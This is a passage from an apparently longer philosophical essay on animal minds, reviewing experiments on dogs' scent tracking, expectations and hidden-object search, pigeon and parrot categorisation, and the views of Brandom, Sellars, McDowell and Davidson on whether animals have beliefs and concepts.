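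### Which way did the walker go?

A dog that joins a person's trail in the middle has to work out which way the person went. Thesen, Steen and Døving (1993), in *Behaviour of dogs during olfactory tracking*, studied this in four trained German shepherds, which wore head microphones that picked up their sniffing. Each dog approached the trail at right angles, so its approach didn't favour either direction. It searched until it found the trail, took some time to decide on a direction, and then set off. The dogs went the right way in all ten tests on 20-minute-old tracks across grass and all ten on 3-minute-old tracks across concrete. Guessing would produce 20 correct choices in a row about once in a million attempts.

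Hepper and Wells (2005), in *How many footsteps do dogs need to determine the direction of an odour trail?*, looked for the cue dogs use to tell which way a trail runs. A person walked across 21 squares of carpet, leaving one footprint on each, and six dogs came to the middle of the trail from the side. The dogs chose the right direction more often than they would have by chance. When the researchers shuffled the squares, the dogs could no longer tell the direction, so the cue must lie in the order of the footprints. Bräuer and Blasi (2021), in *Dogs display owner-specific expectations based on olfaction*, report that trained dogs need as few as five footprints, even an hour after the person has passed.

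The dogs probably detect that each footprint is slightly fresher than the one before. If someone takes two steps a second, the first and fifth footprints are two seconds apart, and after an hour their ages differ by about one part in 1,800. Detecting so small a difference is impressive, but the bacterium also finds its way by comparing one reading with the next. This evidence is consistent with Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's claim that a bloodhound on a trail predicts nothing, because a dog could follow the fresher footprints without expecting anything at the end.

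### The wrong toy at the end of the trail

Juliane Bräuer and Julia Belger tested whether dogs do expect something by laying a trail with one toy and sometimes leaving a different toy at the end. Their 2018 experiment, reprinted in Bräuer (2021) in *Perspectives on Dog–Human Interactions*, involved 25 police and rescue dogs and 23 family dogs. For each dog, the researchers chose two toys that it fetched about equally readily. An experimenter then slid one of them along the floor through two rooms and into a third, to one of four hiding places behind low barriers. She took the toy away in a plastic bag and put either the same toy or the other one in the hiding place. A second person, who didn't know which toy was there, sent the dog to search from about 18 metres away. Each dog had four trials, two with the matching toy and two with the wrong one.

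On the first trial, significantly more dogs hesitated over the wrong toy than over the matching one (p = 0.026, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2.6% of the time). Only two dogs hesitated over a matching toy on that trial, and both were working with a stranger. Over all four trials, however, the dogs hesitated no more over the wrong toy than over the matching one. Bräuer and Belger counted a dog as hesitating if it had clearly noticed the toy but didn't fetch it at once, or if it picked the toy up and dropped it again. In the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *Ball or Stuffed Toy* (2018), Bräuer adds that quite a few dogs went on searching by smell, probably for the toy used to lay the trail.

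If the dogs kept searching, following a scent gradient can't explain it. They had reached the end of the trail and found a toy they liked just as much, so a dog merely drawn to pleasant smells would have had no reason to go on. The dogs must have retained something about the first toy that the second didn't match. The handler didn't know about the swap, so couldn't have given it away.

However, the evidence is weak. Bräuer and Belger compared both hesitation and speed, over all the trials and on the first trial alone, and only one of the four comparisons was significant. With four independent comparisons, there is a 19% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. The dogs also took no longer to fetch the wrong toy, which is surprising if many of them kept looking for the other one. Bräuer and Belger suggest that the hesitation disappeared after the first trial because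 the dogs learned that any toy would earn them a game, or because smells from earlier trials lingered. Both explanations are plausible, but they don't strengthen the first-trial result.

The hesitation also has a simpler explanation. A dog that has been smelling a ball for 18 metres may pause at a different smell just because it is different. Noticing a change requires only a comparison with the recent past, which even *E. coli* can make. Further searching for the ball would be much better evidence of an expectation than a pause is, but the statistics count only hesitations, and the searching appears only in Bräuer's description.

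In 2011 Bräuer and Josep Call found a similar effect with food. They used a cup with a false bottom, so that dogs could see one kind of food go in and then find another. After a swap, the dogs searched more and stayed near the experimenter. But they had seen the food as well as smelled it, so this experiment doesn't show what a dog expects from a scent trail alone.

Bräuer and Blasi call the toy results inconclusive and tested 54 dogs with people instead of toys. One of two people close to the dog, usually its owners, walked through the rooms and sat down in the last one. Then either that person went out by another door and came straight back, or the second person took the seat. The dog's two trials were at least a week apart to keep old smells from interfering. Dogs that found the wrong person were more active on a score that combined sniffing, jumping, touching the person and leaving the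 room (p = 0.015).

This experiment avoids the lingering smells, but the owners knew whether they had swapped places. Bräuer and Blasi found that the dogs' activity didn't depend on how much the owners touched or talked to them, but they accept that emotion in the owners' voices could have affected it. A swap also left the fresh scent of two favourite people in the room instead of one, which might be exciting in itself. The dog's sex and whether it was raining affected the score at least as much as the swap did.

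Together, these experiments make it more likely than not that a dog on a familiar trail expects a particular thing or person at the end. If so, the 1943 claim was wrong about such dogs, because they would be predicting what they will find, even if they can't tell from the smell where their target will go next.

### Where the food used to be

A much simpler experiment gives better evidence that a dog can pursue something that isn't there. An owner hides food under one of two cups while the dog watches, then blocks the dog's view and moves the food to the other cup. MRCVSonline, a veterinary news site, reports that most dogs went to the cup where they had last seen the food. The owners ran the test at home and sent in their results, but Evan MacLean of Duke University says seven research groups have replicated the finding.

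A dog that followed the smell of the food should have gone to the right cup. Unintended hints from people are a common worry in experiments with dogs, but here the owner knew where the food was, so hints would have made the mistake less likely. The dogs seem to have gone to the empty cup because of something they retained from seeing the food. Scheffler had objected that a search for a missing thing can't depend on signals from it, and the empty cup held no signals from the food, apart from any smell left behind.

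One could still explain the result by saying that the dog had associated that cup with food, or had simply turned toward it and was ready to go. On either explanation, some inner state lasts after the food is out of sight, but that state is not about the food. Psychologists have tried to learn more about such states with tasks they first used on human infants.

In the *visible displacement* task, the animal watches an object go into its hiding place. Dogs are good at this. In one experiment, they found an object in one of four boxes after delays of up to four minutes, even though a barrier had blocked their view of the boxes, so they can't have done it by keeping their eyes on the right one.

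The *invisible displacement* task is harder. An experimenter puts an object in a container, moves the container behind a screen and secretly leaves the object there. The experimenter then brings the container out and shows the animal that it is empty. The animal did not see the object leave the container, so it has to work out that the object is behind the screen. Jean Piaget, a psychologist who studied how children learn to understand objects, linked success at this task to the last of six stages in infancy.

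Experiments in the early 1990s suggested that dogs could find an object after it was moved out of sight inside a container. In 2004, Collier-Baker and colleagues found that the dogs' success could depend on where the container ended up. If the experimenter leaves the empty container next to the correct screen, a dog can succeed by searching beside it, without working out anything about the object. When such cues no longer indicated the correct screen, the dogs stopped searching accurately. Fiset and LeBlanc (2007), in *Invisible displacement understanding in domestic dogs (Canis familiaris)*, also investigated whether visual cues guide the dogs' search, rather than a mental representation of the object's path.

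*Now You See It, Now You Don't*, a review of this research, nevertheless concludes that dogs can understand invisible displacements and remember them for some time. *What do dogs know about hidden objects?* describes an easier version of the task that provides part of the support. An experimenter puts an object in one of two containers at the ends of a beam and turns the beam 90 degrees, and dogs then search accurately. But the object stays in its container, so a dog only has to keep track of the container. In the standard version, the dog has to infer from an empty container that the object is somewhere else.

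Dogs can remember where a hidden object is, and can probably follow it when its container moves, but it is doubtful that they can infer a move they did not see. A dog that buried its own bone only needs to remember where it is.

### A ball that fails to reappear

Researchers can also study a dog's expectations by showing it something impossible. Völter, Tomašić and colleagues (2023) did this in three experiments, reported in *Dogs’ expectations about occlusion events*. In the first, 14 dogs rested their chins on a support and watched an animation of a ball rolling behind a pole too thin to hide it. The ball either came out on the other side or vanished. When it vanished, the dogs' pupils grew wider and they looked at the pole for longer.

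In the second experiment, 17 dogs, most of them from the first experiment, watched a ball roll behind two screens with a gap between them. In the impossible version, the ball never appeared in the gap but still came out at the far end. The dogs' pupils were again wider than in the normal version. They also looked at the gap when the ball should have been there. This could mean that they expected the ball. But they had already watched it cross the same path at the same speed without screens, so their eyes may have repeated a movement they had just learned.

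The third experiment used a real ball on a small stage and 63 dogs. Each dog watched either the normal or the impossible version, then had three minutes with a copy of the ball and two other toys. Dogs that saw the impossible version spent an average of 43.9 seconds with the ball, compared with 16.4 seconds for the others. The difference was significant when time with the ball was measured as a share of the three minutes (p = 0.040), but not quite when it was measured as a share of the time spent with all the toys (p = 0.057).

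The dogs in the first two experiments watched animations, so they can't have picked up hints from a person moving the ball. In the third, the owners wore blindfolds and the experimenter stayed out of sight behind the stage. The dogs also weren't simply reacting to the ball going out of sight, since their pupils did not seem to widen when it went behind the second screen in the normal version of the second experiment.

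Dogs may well have learned by association what usually happens when one thing passes behind another, since they have often seen it. *Dogs' ability to follow temporarily invisible moving objects* (2022) concludes that experience shapes how dogs track and expect such objects. According to Völter and colleagues, dogs also don't seem to expect unsupported objects to fall, so they may not have a general understanding of how objects behave. But a learned expectation can still be wrong, and association would explain where the dog's expectation came from without showing that the dog had none.

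### Making the reward worthless

A dog could expect a bone at the end of the garden and still not dig because it wants the bone. It might dig there out of habit, as someone might set off for the office on a day off. Psychologists distinguish the two with a test called outcome devaluation, which has three steps:

1. Train the animal to do something for a reward, such as pressing a lever for food.
2. Make the reward worthless to the animal somewhere else, for instance by feeding it that food until it wants no more, or by making it ill after it eats the food.
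3. Let the animal press the lever again, but give it no reward.

If the rewards only strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, that link is still just as strong, and the animal should keep pressing at first. If the animal presses because it wants the food and expects pressing to produce it, it should press less from the start. The experimenter gives no food in the last step because the animal might otherwise learn during that step that pressing now brings something unpleasant.

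*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reports two experiments of this kind. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and received another food whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then put some rats off the food they had worked for, and others off the free food, by making them ill after they ate it. When the rats could press again, those put off the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference.

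The amount of training also matters. Adams reported in 1982 that rats trained with 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less after the food was made repulsive, while rats trained with 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the food. The same movement can therefore start as a way to get an outcome and become a habit, and an observer who saw only the pressing could not tell which it was.

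In 1985 Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to press a lever and pull a chain. One action produced food pellets and the other a sugar solution. After having its fill of one reward, a rat did less of the action that had produced it. A general loss of appetite would have reduced both actions equally.

A chain of associations, from the lever to the pellets and from the pellets to being full or ill, could also explain this, but it would include an inner state that stands for the pellets, which the simpler habit explanation was meant to avoid. The chain is a theory of how a rat acts for an outcome, so it doesn't show that the rat has no outcome in mind.

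There seems to be no published devaluation test of this kind with dogs. In another experiment by Belger and Bräuer, dogs fetched good food faster than poor food, but this could be because a better reward builds a stronger habit. A trainer could easily run a proper test by teaching a dog to dig in a sandbox for sausage and push open a door for cheese, letting it eat as much sausage as it wanted, and then releasing it with nothing in either place. If the dog neglected the sandbox from the start, it had been digging for the sausage. Rats pass the test after moderate training, so dogs probably would too, but this is a guess until someone tries it.

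### When is a memory a belief?

Someone might accept that a dog remembers where its bone is but deny that it *believes* anything. In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen reply to the argument that we can't say what animals believe, so we may not credit them with beliefs. Davidson held that nobody can have a belief about a squirrel without endless other beliefs about squirrels, trees and so on. The philosopher Stephen Stich thought that animals might have beliefs, but that they share too few of ours for us to put theirs into words.

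Starzak and Newen think we can discover that an animal has beliefs before we know what those beliefs are, by studying how flexibly it uses information. When an ant smells a certain acid on a dead nestmate, it carries the body out of the nest. If we know that the ant has detected the acid, we can predict more or less what it will do. But a belief alone doesn't determine what someone will do. Someone who believes that the sun is shining may go to the beach to get a tan or stay at home to avoid skin cancer.

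The piping plover falls somewhere in between. This bird pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, and it can learn which people are harmless. So it learns when to perform the display, but once it identifies a predator near the nest, it always responds the same way.

Starzak and Newen set three criteria for belief:

1. The animal has states that carry information and are sufficiently separate from its motives. It can combine them with other information and with different wants.
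2. These states have some structure, typically with parts that stand for objects, properties or substances.
3. The animal is sensitive to new information, groups together information about the same object or kind of situation, and adjusts its states in the light of new evidence.

Starzak and Newen illustrate the criteria with rats in an eight-arm maze. The rats can learn that if the second arm has ordinary food in the morning, the seventh will have chocolate at midday. They can also quickly learn new combinations, so Starzak and Newen think a rat's state has separate parts for the kind of food, the place and the time.

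*E. coli* doesn't meet the first criterion, because its record of the last few seconds only changes how soon it tumbles. Starzak and Newen include dogs among the animals to which it is useful to ascribe beliefs. The search experiments support this most strongly on the third criterion. If Bräuer and Belger are right, the dogs at first expected a particular toy and then learned that either would do. There is also a little evidence for the second criterion. In 2008 Kaminski, Fischer and Call tested two dogs that had learned to fetch objects by name, and from the second trial on, one of them went to the room that held the object.

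The first criterion is the hardest to assess. In nearly all these experiments, the dog uses what it knows about a hidden thing only to get that thing. The evidence would be more convincing if the same dog used its memory of where the bone was to dig when hungry, to keep a rival away, and to leave the spot alone once such bones had made it ill. Many owners would say they have seen the first two, but a controlled experiment would be better evidence.

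Because the criteria allow for degrees, Starzak and Newen accept that even honeybees can have simple beliefs. This fits the evidence better than a sharp line between dogs and other animals would. It also doesn't rule out a difference in kind between animals and simpler organisms. An animal that can use one piece of information for two purposes can do something that *E. coli* cannot, even if other animals can use it for many more.

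Starzak and Newen point out that we describe one another's beliefs only approximately, just as we do a dog's. In an example they borrow, a boy comes home crying from his first day at school. His mother may explain that he thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict, even if he doesn't know the teacher is Mexican. Similarly, "the dog believes the bone is by the fence" can explain why the dog digs there even if it doesn't think of the thing as a bone.

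### Flexible means, errors and ownership

The dog's means are far more flexible than the bacterium's. In the toy experiment, the dogs sniffed in three quarters of the trials, sometimes at the ground, sometimes in the air and often both. They sniffed more when the toy was in one of the two outer hiding places, and took no longer to fetch it from there. They probably used their noses when they couldn't find the toy by sight. In work described in eLife, a research team used machine learning to find the best way to search for a scent, and concluded that animals that switch between sniffing the ground and the air take advantage of how scents travel.

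Dogs also use memory when scent isn't enough. The naturalist George Romanes described losing his terrier in a crowded London park and watching it from a seat. The dog went back to where it had last seen him, picked up his scent there and followed all his zigzags. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates the kind of variety that Bennett's unity condition requires. Sight, scent and memory all serve one search, and it would be hard to describe what they have in common without mentioning what the dog is looking for.

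In another of Bräuer's experiments with Belger, a reward lay behind one of two V-shaped fences, and the dogs could check through a gap before choosing which to walk round. They checked more often when they hadn't seen where the reward went. The dogs needn't have been aware of their own ignorance to do this, since uncertainty might simply slow a dog down and make it look around. Checking still gives them another way to find the reward.

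A dog can also be wrong about something absent. The best evidence is that dogs go to a cup that no longer holds the food. The toy experiment helps to show that this kind of error is an error by the dog's own standard. Of the 48 dogs, 39 looked in an empty hiding place at least once. In 36 of the 61 such cases after the first trial, that place had held the toy on the previous trial. Habit or a trace of scent may have led the dogs there, but they kept searching, and they fetched the toy in all but 14 of 192 trials. What they retained from the previous trial sent them to a place, and they went elsewhere when they found nothing there, whereas a thermostat with a match under it does nothing comparable.

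The dog owns at least some of its goals. Like the bacterium, it needs food to stay alive, and nobody gave it that need. People have bred and trained dogs to serve human purposes, but a dog's goal can still differ from theirs. The police want a search dog to find explosives, while the dog may only want the game that follows. A devaluation test could help separate the two goals. If the dog stopped searching as soon as it tired of the game, even though the police still wanted the explosives found, its own wants would be controlling the search.

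## Rusting iron and a parrot that says "red"

A dog that carries off bones and leaves sticks is sorting what it finds. In a sense, so is a piece of iron, which rusts in damp air and stays bright in dry air. Robert Brandom writes in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* that iron classifies its surroundings as one of two kinds, depending on whether it rusts. His other example is a parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees something red. Even if the parrot and a person with good eyesight gave the same answers for a hundred painted cards, Brandom would think that only the person has the concept of red.

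The iron, the parrot and the person all show reliable differential response, meaning that they regularly react one way to one sort of stimulus and another way to others. This doesn't give the iron a concept of dampness. A nail in a sealed jar of boiled water hardly rusts, because boiling drives out the oxygen that rusting requires. The nail is soaking wet, but nobody would say it had mistaken the water for dry air. "Damp" is our word for the conditions in which iron usually rusts, and the iron makes no mistake when it is damp and doesn't rust.

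The parrot is a harder case because it says English words. If it says "That's red" when it sees an orange, the trainer will call this a mistake. But the trainer could have taught it to whistle at red things, or to say "That's green", and the parrot would have had no reason to object. As far as the example goes, the words mean something only to the trainer. Brandom thinks it doesn't help to say that the person is aware of the red and the parrot isn't, because "aware" here just means that the person understands what she is saying, which is what needs explaining.

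### The argument from inference

Brandom takes his explanation from Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher who published the essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" in 1956. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The iron, the parrot and a person who reports that something is red all respond reliably to some difference in their surroundings.
2. The iron has no concept of dampness, and the parrot has no concept of red.
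3. Reliable differential response is therefore not enough for a concept.
4. The person can also use "That's red" in reasoning. She knows that it follows from "That's scarlet", that "That's coloured" follows from it, and that it rules out "That's green".
5. This is what makes her report express a concept. A report expresses a concept only if the reporter grasps at least some of what follows from it, what supports it and what it rules out.
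6. These inferences involve other concepts, so nobody can have only one concept.

The person doesn't need to know any logic. Anyone who understands "west" and "east" can see that if Pittsburgh is west of Princeton, then Princeton is east of Pittsburgh. Likewise, someone who sees lightning can expect thunder. Sellars called these material inferences because their content, not their logical form, makes them good. Other philosophers would say that the person who expects thunder relies on an unstated premise, "If there is lightning, there will be thunder." Brandom asks what we gain by crediting people with a hidden grasp of logic when they only need to be able to tell good inferences from bad ones.

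Inferences alone wouldn't be enough either. If we swapped "red" with "green", "scarlet" with "emerald" and so on for all colour words, most of the inferences among them would still hold. Something has to connect "red" with red things, and a reliable response is the obvious candidate. Brandom can accept this, since he thinks a report needs both the response, which the parrot has, and the inferences, which it lacks. A person blind from birth might learn the inferences without having the response.

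The argument is weakest where it moves from what the parrot lacks to what a concept requires, because the imagined parrot lacks much more than inference. It responds to red things only by making one sound. It doesn't search for a red thing it saw earlier, use redness to tell ripe fruit from unripe, or find out that it was wrong. Perhaps one of these abilities would be enough for a concept. Starzak and Newen would credit an animal with a belief if it could combine a piece of information with different wants, but the iron and parrot examples don't help us decide whether that standard is too generous.

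This reflects an older disagreement about whether to start with representation or inference. Brandom describes a dominant tradition since Descartes that explains good inferences by what our ideas represent. A minority, including Spinoza and Leibniz, explained representation by inference instead. Millikan and Dretske belong with the majority, since they use a state's function to explain how it can be about something. On their approach, an animal's state could be about red things before the animal could infer anything from it. The parrot example will persuade someone who already starts with inference, but it gives others little reason to change their minds.

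### McDowell on assessing reasons

John McDowell, Brandom's colleague at Pittsburgh, drew a stricter conclusion from Sellars. In *Mind and World* (1994), he argued that concepts belong to a capacity to assess reasons, which includes being ready to reconsider one's beliefs and the connections between them. Sellars's story about a tie shop illustrates this. The shop has just installed electric lighting, which makes a blue tie look green. The shop assistant says the tie is green, until a friend shows it to him outside. He learns to distrust the indoor light and to say only that the tie *looks* green. A parrot trained to name colours would say "green" indoors and "blue" outdoors and show no sign of noticing the conflict.

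McDowell did not think animals are like thermostats. He held that they perceive features of their environment and can feel pain and fear, but that their lives consist of dealing with problems and opportunities set by their biological needs. He later gave the example of an animal fleeing from danger, which is a reason to flee and which the animal responds to. Unlike a person, though, the animal can't step back from its urge to run and ask whether the danger is a good enough reason. McDowell thought that only a creature that can do this responds to reasons *as reasons* and has concepts in his sense.

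This places animals between the thermostat and the human being, a position Brandom's examples leave empty. But people often don't step back to assess things either. Someone who ducks when a ball flies at her head has no time to, and McDowell would still say that her concepts shape what she sees. The difference between her and a dog that ducks would then depend on what she could do when she has more time. It is not obvious why an ability she isn't using should change the nature of what she is doing now. Alice Crary has also challenged McDowell's view of dogs.

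### Is this a discovery about concepts?

Many psychologists use the word "concept" much more freely. Zentall (2008) concludes that nonhuman animals can acquire a wide variety of concepts and probably learn them through similar processes. A psychologist who says a pigeon has the concept of a tree and a philosopher who denies it may agree about everything the pigeon can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with empathy. Some scientists say an animal has empathy if it catches another animal's emotion, but other accounts would not count this as empathy.

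Requiring a concept to play a part in inference is therefore partly a decision about how to use the word "concept". In another text, Brandom gives his topic as "the nature of the conceptual as such" and calls this a choice. There is a reason for the choice. Someone who learns that a berry is a yew berry, and who knows that yew seeds are poisonous, can keep the berry away from a child without anyone having to fall ill first. A creature that could only say "yew" at yews couldn't do this. Responses that play a part in inference really do differ from those that don't, and the difference may well be one in kind. But Brandom's argument doesn't show that the word "concept" already carried this requirement, or that nothing less deserves the name.

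Those who have a concept can also grasp it to different degrees. Brandom requires mastery of only some of a concept's inferences, and he doesn't say how many. A child may know that a red ball isn't green without knowing that scarlet is a shade of red.

### Whether the inferences must be put into words

Sellars connected concepts with making claims and giving and asking for reasons. Brandom describes the mastery he requires as practical, and writes in *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* that to be rational is "to tell in practice what is a reason for what". That seems to leave open whether an animal could do it without words, although making claims and giving reasons sound like things only speakers can do.

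A dog that hides under the bed when it sees lightning, before any thunder, behaves as if it had made what Sellars calls a material inference. It may have inferred that thunder was coming, or the flash may simply have triggered its fear of the noise. Sellars listed and rejected the view that material inferences are only associations that look like inferences.

One test would be whether further information can cancel the response. Suppose the dog sees a flash but also sees a photographer holding a camera, and stays where it is. A sceptic could say that it had learned separately that cameras are quiet. But if the dog coped with many unfamiliar combinations, the sceptic would have to assume a separate piece of learning for each, and it would be simpler to say that the dog was drawing conclusions from what it knew.

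Behaviour could therefore be evidence of inference, at least in principle. Brandom elsewhere says a concept user must draw consequences, find reasons and reject incompatible commitments. An animal might do something like drawing consequences and rejecting incompatible commitments through its next actions. It is much harder to see how it could show, without language, that it was considering whether a reason was a good one. McDowell's version comes close to requiring language, but Brandom's need not require it if we take "practical" literally.

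### Infants

Infants sort things long before they can talk, and a toddler who has just learned to say "red" may reason with the word no better than the imagined parrot does. If concepts come only in groups, it is puzzling how a child acquires the first few.

Sellars accepted that children learn by picking up many separate habits of response, but he thought these habits become concepts only once enough of them are connected. McDowell similarly held that humans start life as mere animals and become thinkers through their upbringing. Neither has to say exactly when this happens, since small steps can end in a difference in kind, as they did with the heated oil. But this means that a toddler's "red" and a parrot's "red" may be alike for a time, and that they differ mainly because the toddler's word will later express a concept.

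Research on infants also suggests that they can acquire one idea of a pair before the other. Hochmann, Carey and Mehler (2018) reported that infants can learn a rule about things that are the same, but fail to learn at the same time a rule about things that are different. If grasping "same" requires grasping that it rules out "different", these infants might not have the concept "same", even though sameness guides what they do. Many developmental psychologists would probably say instead that the infants have a simple version of it.

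### Pigeons that sort photographs

Brandom's parrot is imaginary, but psychologists have trained real birds on harder tasks. In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland taught pigeons to peck a key only when shown a photograph with people in it. In *Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable, 1976), four pigeons learned to pick out photographs of trees, three photographs of water, and four photographs of a particular woman.

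Each session had 80 slides, about half of them with the target. Pecking at a slide with the target sometimes brought food, while pecking at any other slide brought none and kept it on the screen for longer. After about 75 sessions, the researchers ran ten sessions with only new photographs. They then calculated the chance that a pigeon would peck faster at a photograph with the target than at one without it, which would be 50% for a pigeon that couldn't tell them apart. The average was about 85% for trees and 79% for both water and the woman. In 103 of the 108 sessions, the pigeons did clearly better than chance.

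The photographs shared no obvious feature that the pigeons could have used. Some trees were distant, bare or partly hidden, and the water ranged from the Atlantic Ocean to small puddles. Most of the pigeons correctly rejected a photograph of celery, which is green and leafy, and a photograph of the woman's husband wearing her scarf. When the researchers chose photographs that people would also find difficult, nine of the eleven birds did little better than chance. This suggests that the birds relied on roughly what a person would look for, not on a stray sound from the projector.

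Herrnstein and colleagues were therefore justified in saying that the pigeons could handle an open-ended category. This is far more than rusting, but it meets very little of the inferential demand. One could say that a pigeon concludes from a tree that there will be food, but that is a single consequence, and it holds only in the experimenter's box. A pigeon that didn't peck may have judged that there was no tree, or just seen nothing worth pecking at. Each bird took part in only one of the three experiments, so none had to recognise both the tree and the water in a picture of a tree beside a pond. The experiments didn't test whether pigeons can make further use of such categories, so they don't show that pigeons can't.

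### A parrot that answers questions

Alex, an African Grey parrot, had many more uses for his words. By the mid-1980s he could name more than 80 objects, several colours, shapes and materials, and quantities up to six. His word for red was "rose". In *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)*, Pepperberg (1987) tested whether he also understood "same" and "different". A trainer held up two objects and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?" Alex had to answer "color", "shape" or "mah-mah" (matter), his word for material. For a green wooden triangle and a blue wooden triangle, the right answer to "What's different?" was "color".

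Alex had learned the task by watching one person question another. The person received the objects for a correct answer and a scolding for a mistake. The two people regularly swapped roles, and Alex could join in. In the tests, his first answer was right for 69 of 99 pairs of fairly familiar objects and 79 of 96 pairs that included unfamiliar ones. Random guessing among the three words would have succeeded about a third of the time. He may have done better with unfamiliar objects because his reward was the objects themselves, and new things were more interesting to chew.

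Alex could still have answered ordinary trials correctly while ignoring the question, by naming the one respect in which the objects matched or the one in which they differed. Pepperberg therefore included trials with two right answers. If the trainer showed him a yellow wooden triangle and a blue wooden triangle and asked "What's same?", he could say "shape" or "mah-mah". If he had picked the odd one out from habit, he would have said "color". He answered 49 of 55 such questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with about 37 expected from guessing.

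The questioners had never trained Alex on this task, and they mixed questions about it with questions on other topics. The main trainer sat with her back to him and repeated what she heard. The questioner could see the objects, so unintended hints remain possible, but a hint would have had to show him which of several words to say. A more serious limitation is that Alex was only one bird, with years of unusual training.

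Alex later learned to say "none" when two objects had nothing in common, or no differences (Pepperberg, 1988, *Comprehension of “absence” by an African Grey parrot*). He was right in over 80% of trials with familiar objects and over 70% with unfamiliar ones. He also learned to answer questions such as "What color bigger?" Such relations are harder than colours, because a tennis ball is smaller than a basketball but bigger than a golf ball (*A Review of the Model/Rival (M/R) Technique for Training Interspecies Communication*). When a trainer asked about two objects of equal size, Alex said "none", although nobody had taught him to use the word for size (Pepperberg, 2020, *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*).

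Alex comes much closer than the pigeons to meeting the inferential demand. Brandom's parrot doesn't treat "That's red" as implying "That's coloured". Alex could answer "What color?" with a colour word, and could say "color" when two things were both yellow. Scientific American credits him with realising that red, green and blue are variants of one category. But he also succeeded with colours he had no word for, so he was probably comparing how the objects looked rather than reasoning from "yellow" to "color". His success is good evidence that he grasped the category, but weaker evidence that he used one word as a reason for another.

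We learn even less from the experiments about which claims Alex's words ruled out or which reasons supported them. He gave one colour when asked for a colour, but the researchers did not test whether he would reject "green" from someone describing a key he had just called "rose". They also did not ask him to give a reason or choose between a good reason and a bad one. His use of "none" for size is probably the best sign of something like inference, because he applied what he had learned in one task to a question of a different kind.

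Pepperberg thinks that whether association can explain all of this depends largely on one's theoretical framework. She adds that anyone who reduced the responses of language-trained dolphins to chains of association would have to do the same with much of human language. That is a fair challenge to the sceptic, but it doesn't show that Alex met the demands he was never tested on.

### What sorting leaves out

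When someone oils the iron, it has no other way to rust. It also makes no errors, has no goals and combines nothing. The imagined parrot is more complicated, because it is a living animal with wants. It may say "That's red" to get a nut, and find another way to get one if the trainer leaves. But its goal is the nut, and only the trainer's standard makes "That's red" wrong when the bird says it when shown an orange. Its words have derived aboutness, like the words on a shopping list.

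Alex shows that this needn't be true of every talking parrot. He used his words to ask for what he wanted, usually refused substitutes, and carried at least one word over to a new kind of question. The examples of the iron and the imagined parrot show that reliable sorting is not enough for having a concept. They leave open whether it also takes the ability to put a category to several uses, to draw inferences with it, or to assess those inferences as reasons.

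## Whether the dog has a concept of a bone

In the early 1970s, the American philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing the neighbour's cat toward an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog doesn't see this, puts its front paws on the oak and barks into the branches. Malcolm expected anyone watching to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

The dog is wrong about where the cat is, much as the dogs that went to an empty cup were wrong about the food. But "cat" and "oak" are the watcher's words, and the dog may not know that oaks differ from maples or that a cat is an animal. Likewise, a dog can want the thing it buried, remember a place, and dig there and find nothing, and someone could still doubt that it thinks of the thing as a bone.

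Malcolm thought we could say that a dog thinks something without crediting it with much. According to *MacIntyre and Malcolm on the Continuity Between the Animal and the Human*, he distinguished thinking from having a thought. It is natural to say that a barking dog thinks the cat is up the tree, but odd to say that it has the thought that the cat is up the tree, because this suggests that it has framed a proposition. Alasdair MacIntyre and Donald Davidson disagreed about whether a creature without language can have conceptual abilities, but both assumed that a creature with beliefs must have them. Malcolm questioned that assumption. His distinction fits the way people talk about dogs, but it doesn't explain what a dog is doing when it thinks without having a thought.

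### Which description is the dog's?

Davidson used Malcolm's dog to argue that animals without language have no beliefs. His three arguments vary greatly in strength.

One argument starts from how finely we distinguish beliefs. Lois Lane can believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is, although they are the same man. When a dog seems to believe that a cat went up an oak, Davidson pointed out, the oak might also be the oldest tree in sight and the tree the cat climbed last time. Nothing the dog does seems to settle whether it thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. The thing in the garden is likewise a bone, a hard object that smells of beef, and whatever the dog had in its mouth yesterday. If no fact decides which of these descriptions matches how the dog thinks of it, it is hard to say what the dog is thinking.

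Davidson meant to undermine our confidence when we say how a dog conceives of something. John Searle and Colin McGinn took him to mean that a creature can't think unless we can establish exactly what it thinks. That would be a poor argument, since failing to prove what a dog thinks doesn't prove that it thinks nothing. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* points out that Davidson said he wasn't relying on that principle.

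Roskies argues in *Davidson on Believers* that Davidson does not justify the step from definite content to language. Even if beliefs and sentences both have definite content, he would also have to show that only language can have it, and he gave no argument for that. She also doubts that all human beliefs are so definite. Someone who sees a shape in the fog and believes that something is there may have no more specific belief about what it is.

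We can also narrow down the dog's way of thinking by experiment. Suppose a dog buries beef bones, bones sawn into cubes and bones soaked in vinegar, but leaves plaster bones and bone-shaped biscuits on the grass. Then it isn't going by shape, and probably not by the smell of beef alone. Colin Allen, Marc Bekoff and José Bermúdez have defended this approach. They would add that when we describe the dog's belief using the word "bone", we can stipulate that the word means no more than the experiments support.

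David Armstrong gave another reply. He thought that when we say a dog believes the cat is up the tree, we usually mean to identify what the belief is about and leave open how the dog conceives of it. Such a description can be true even if no English word matches the dog's way of classifying cats and trees.

This argument of Davidson's therefore shows that "The dog believes the bone is by the fence" is an approximation, but it doesn't rule out that the dog has a belief the sentence approximates.

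### How many beliefs does it take to have one?

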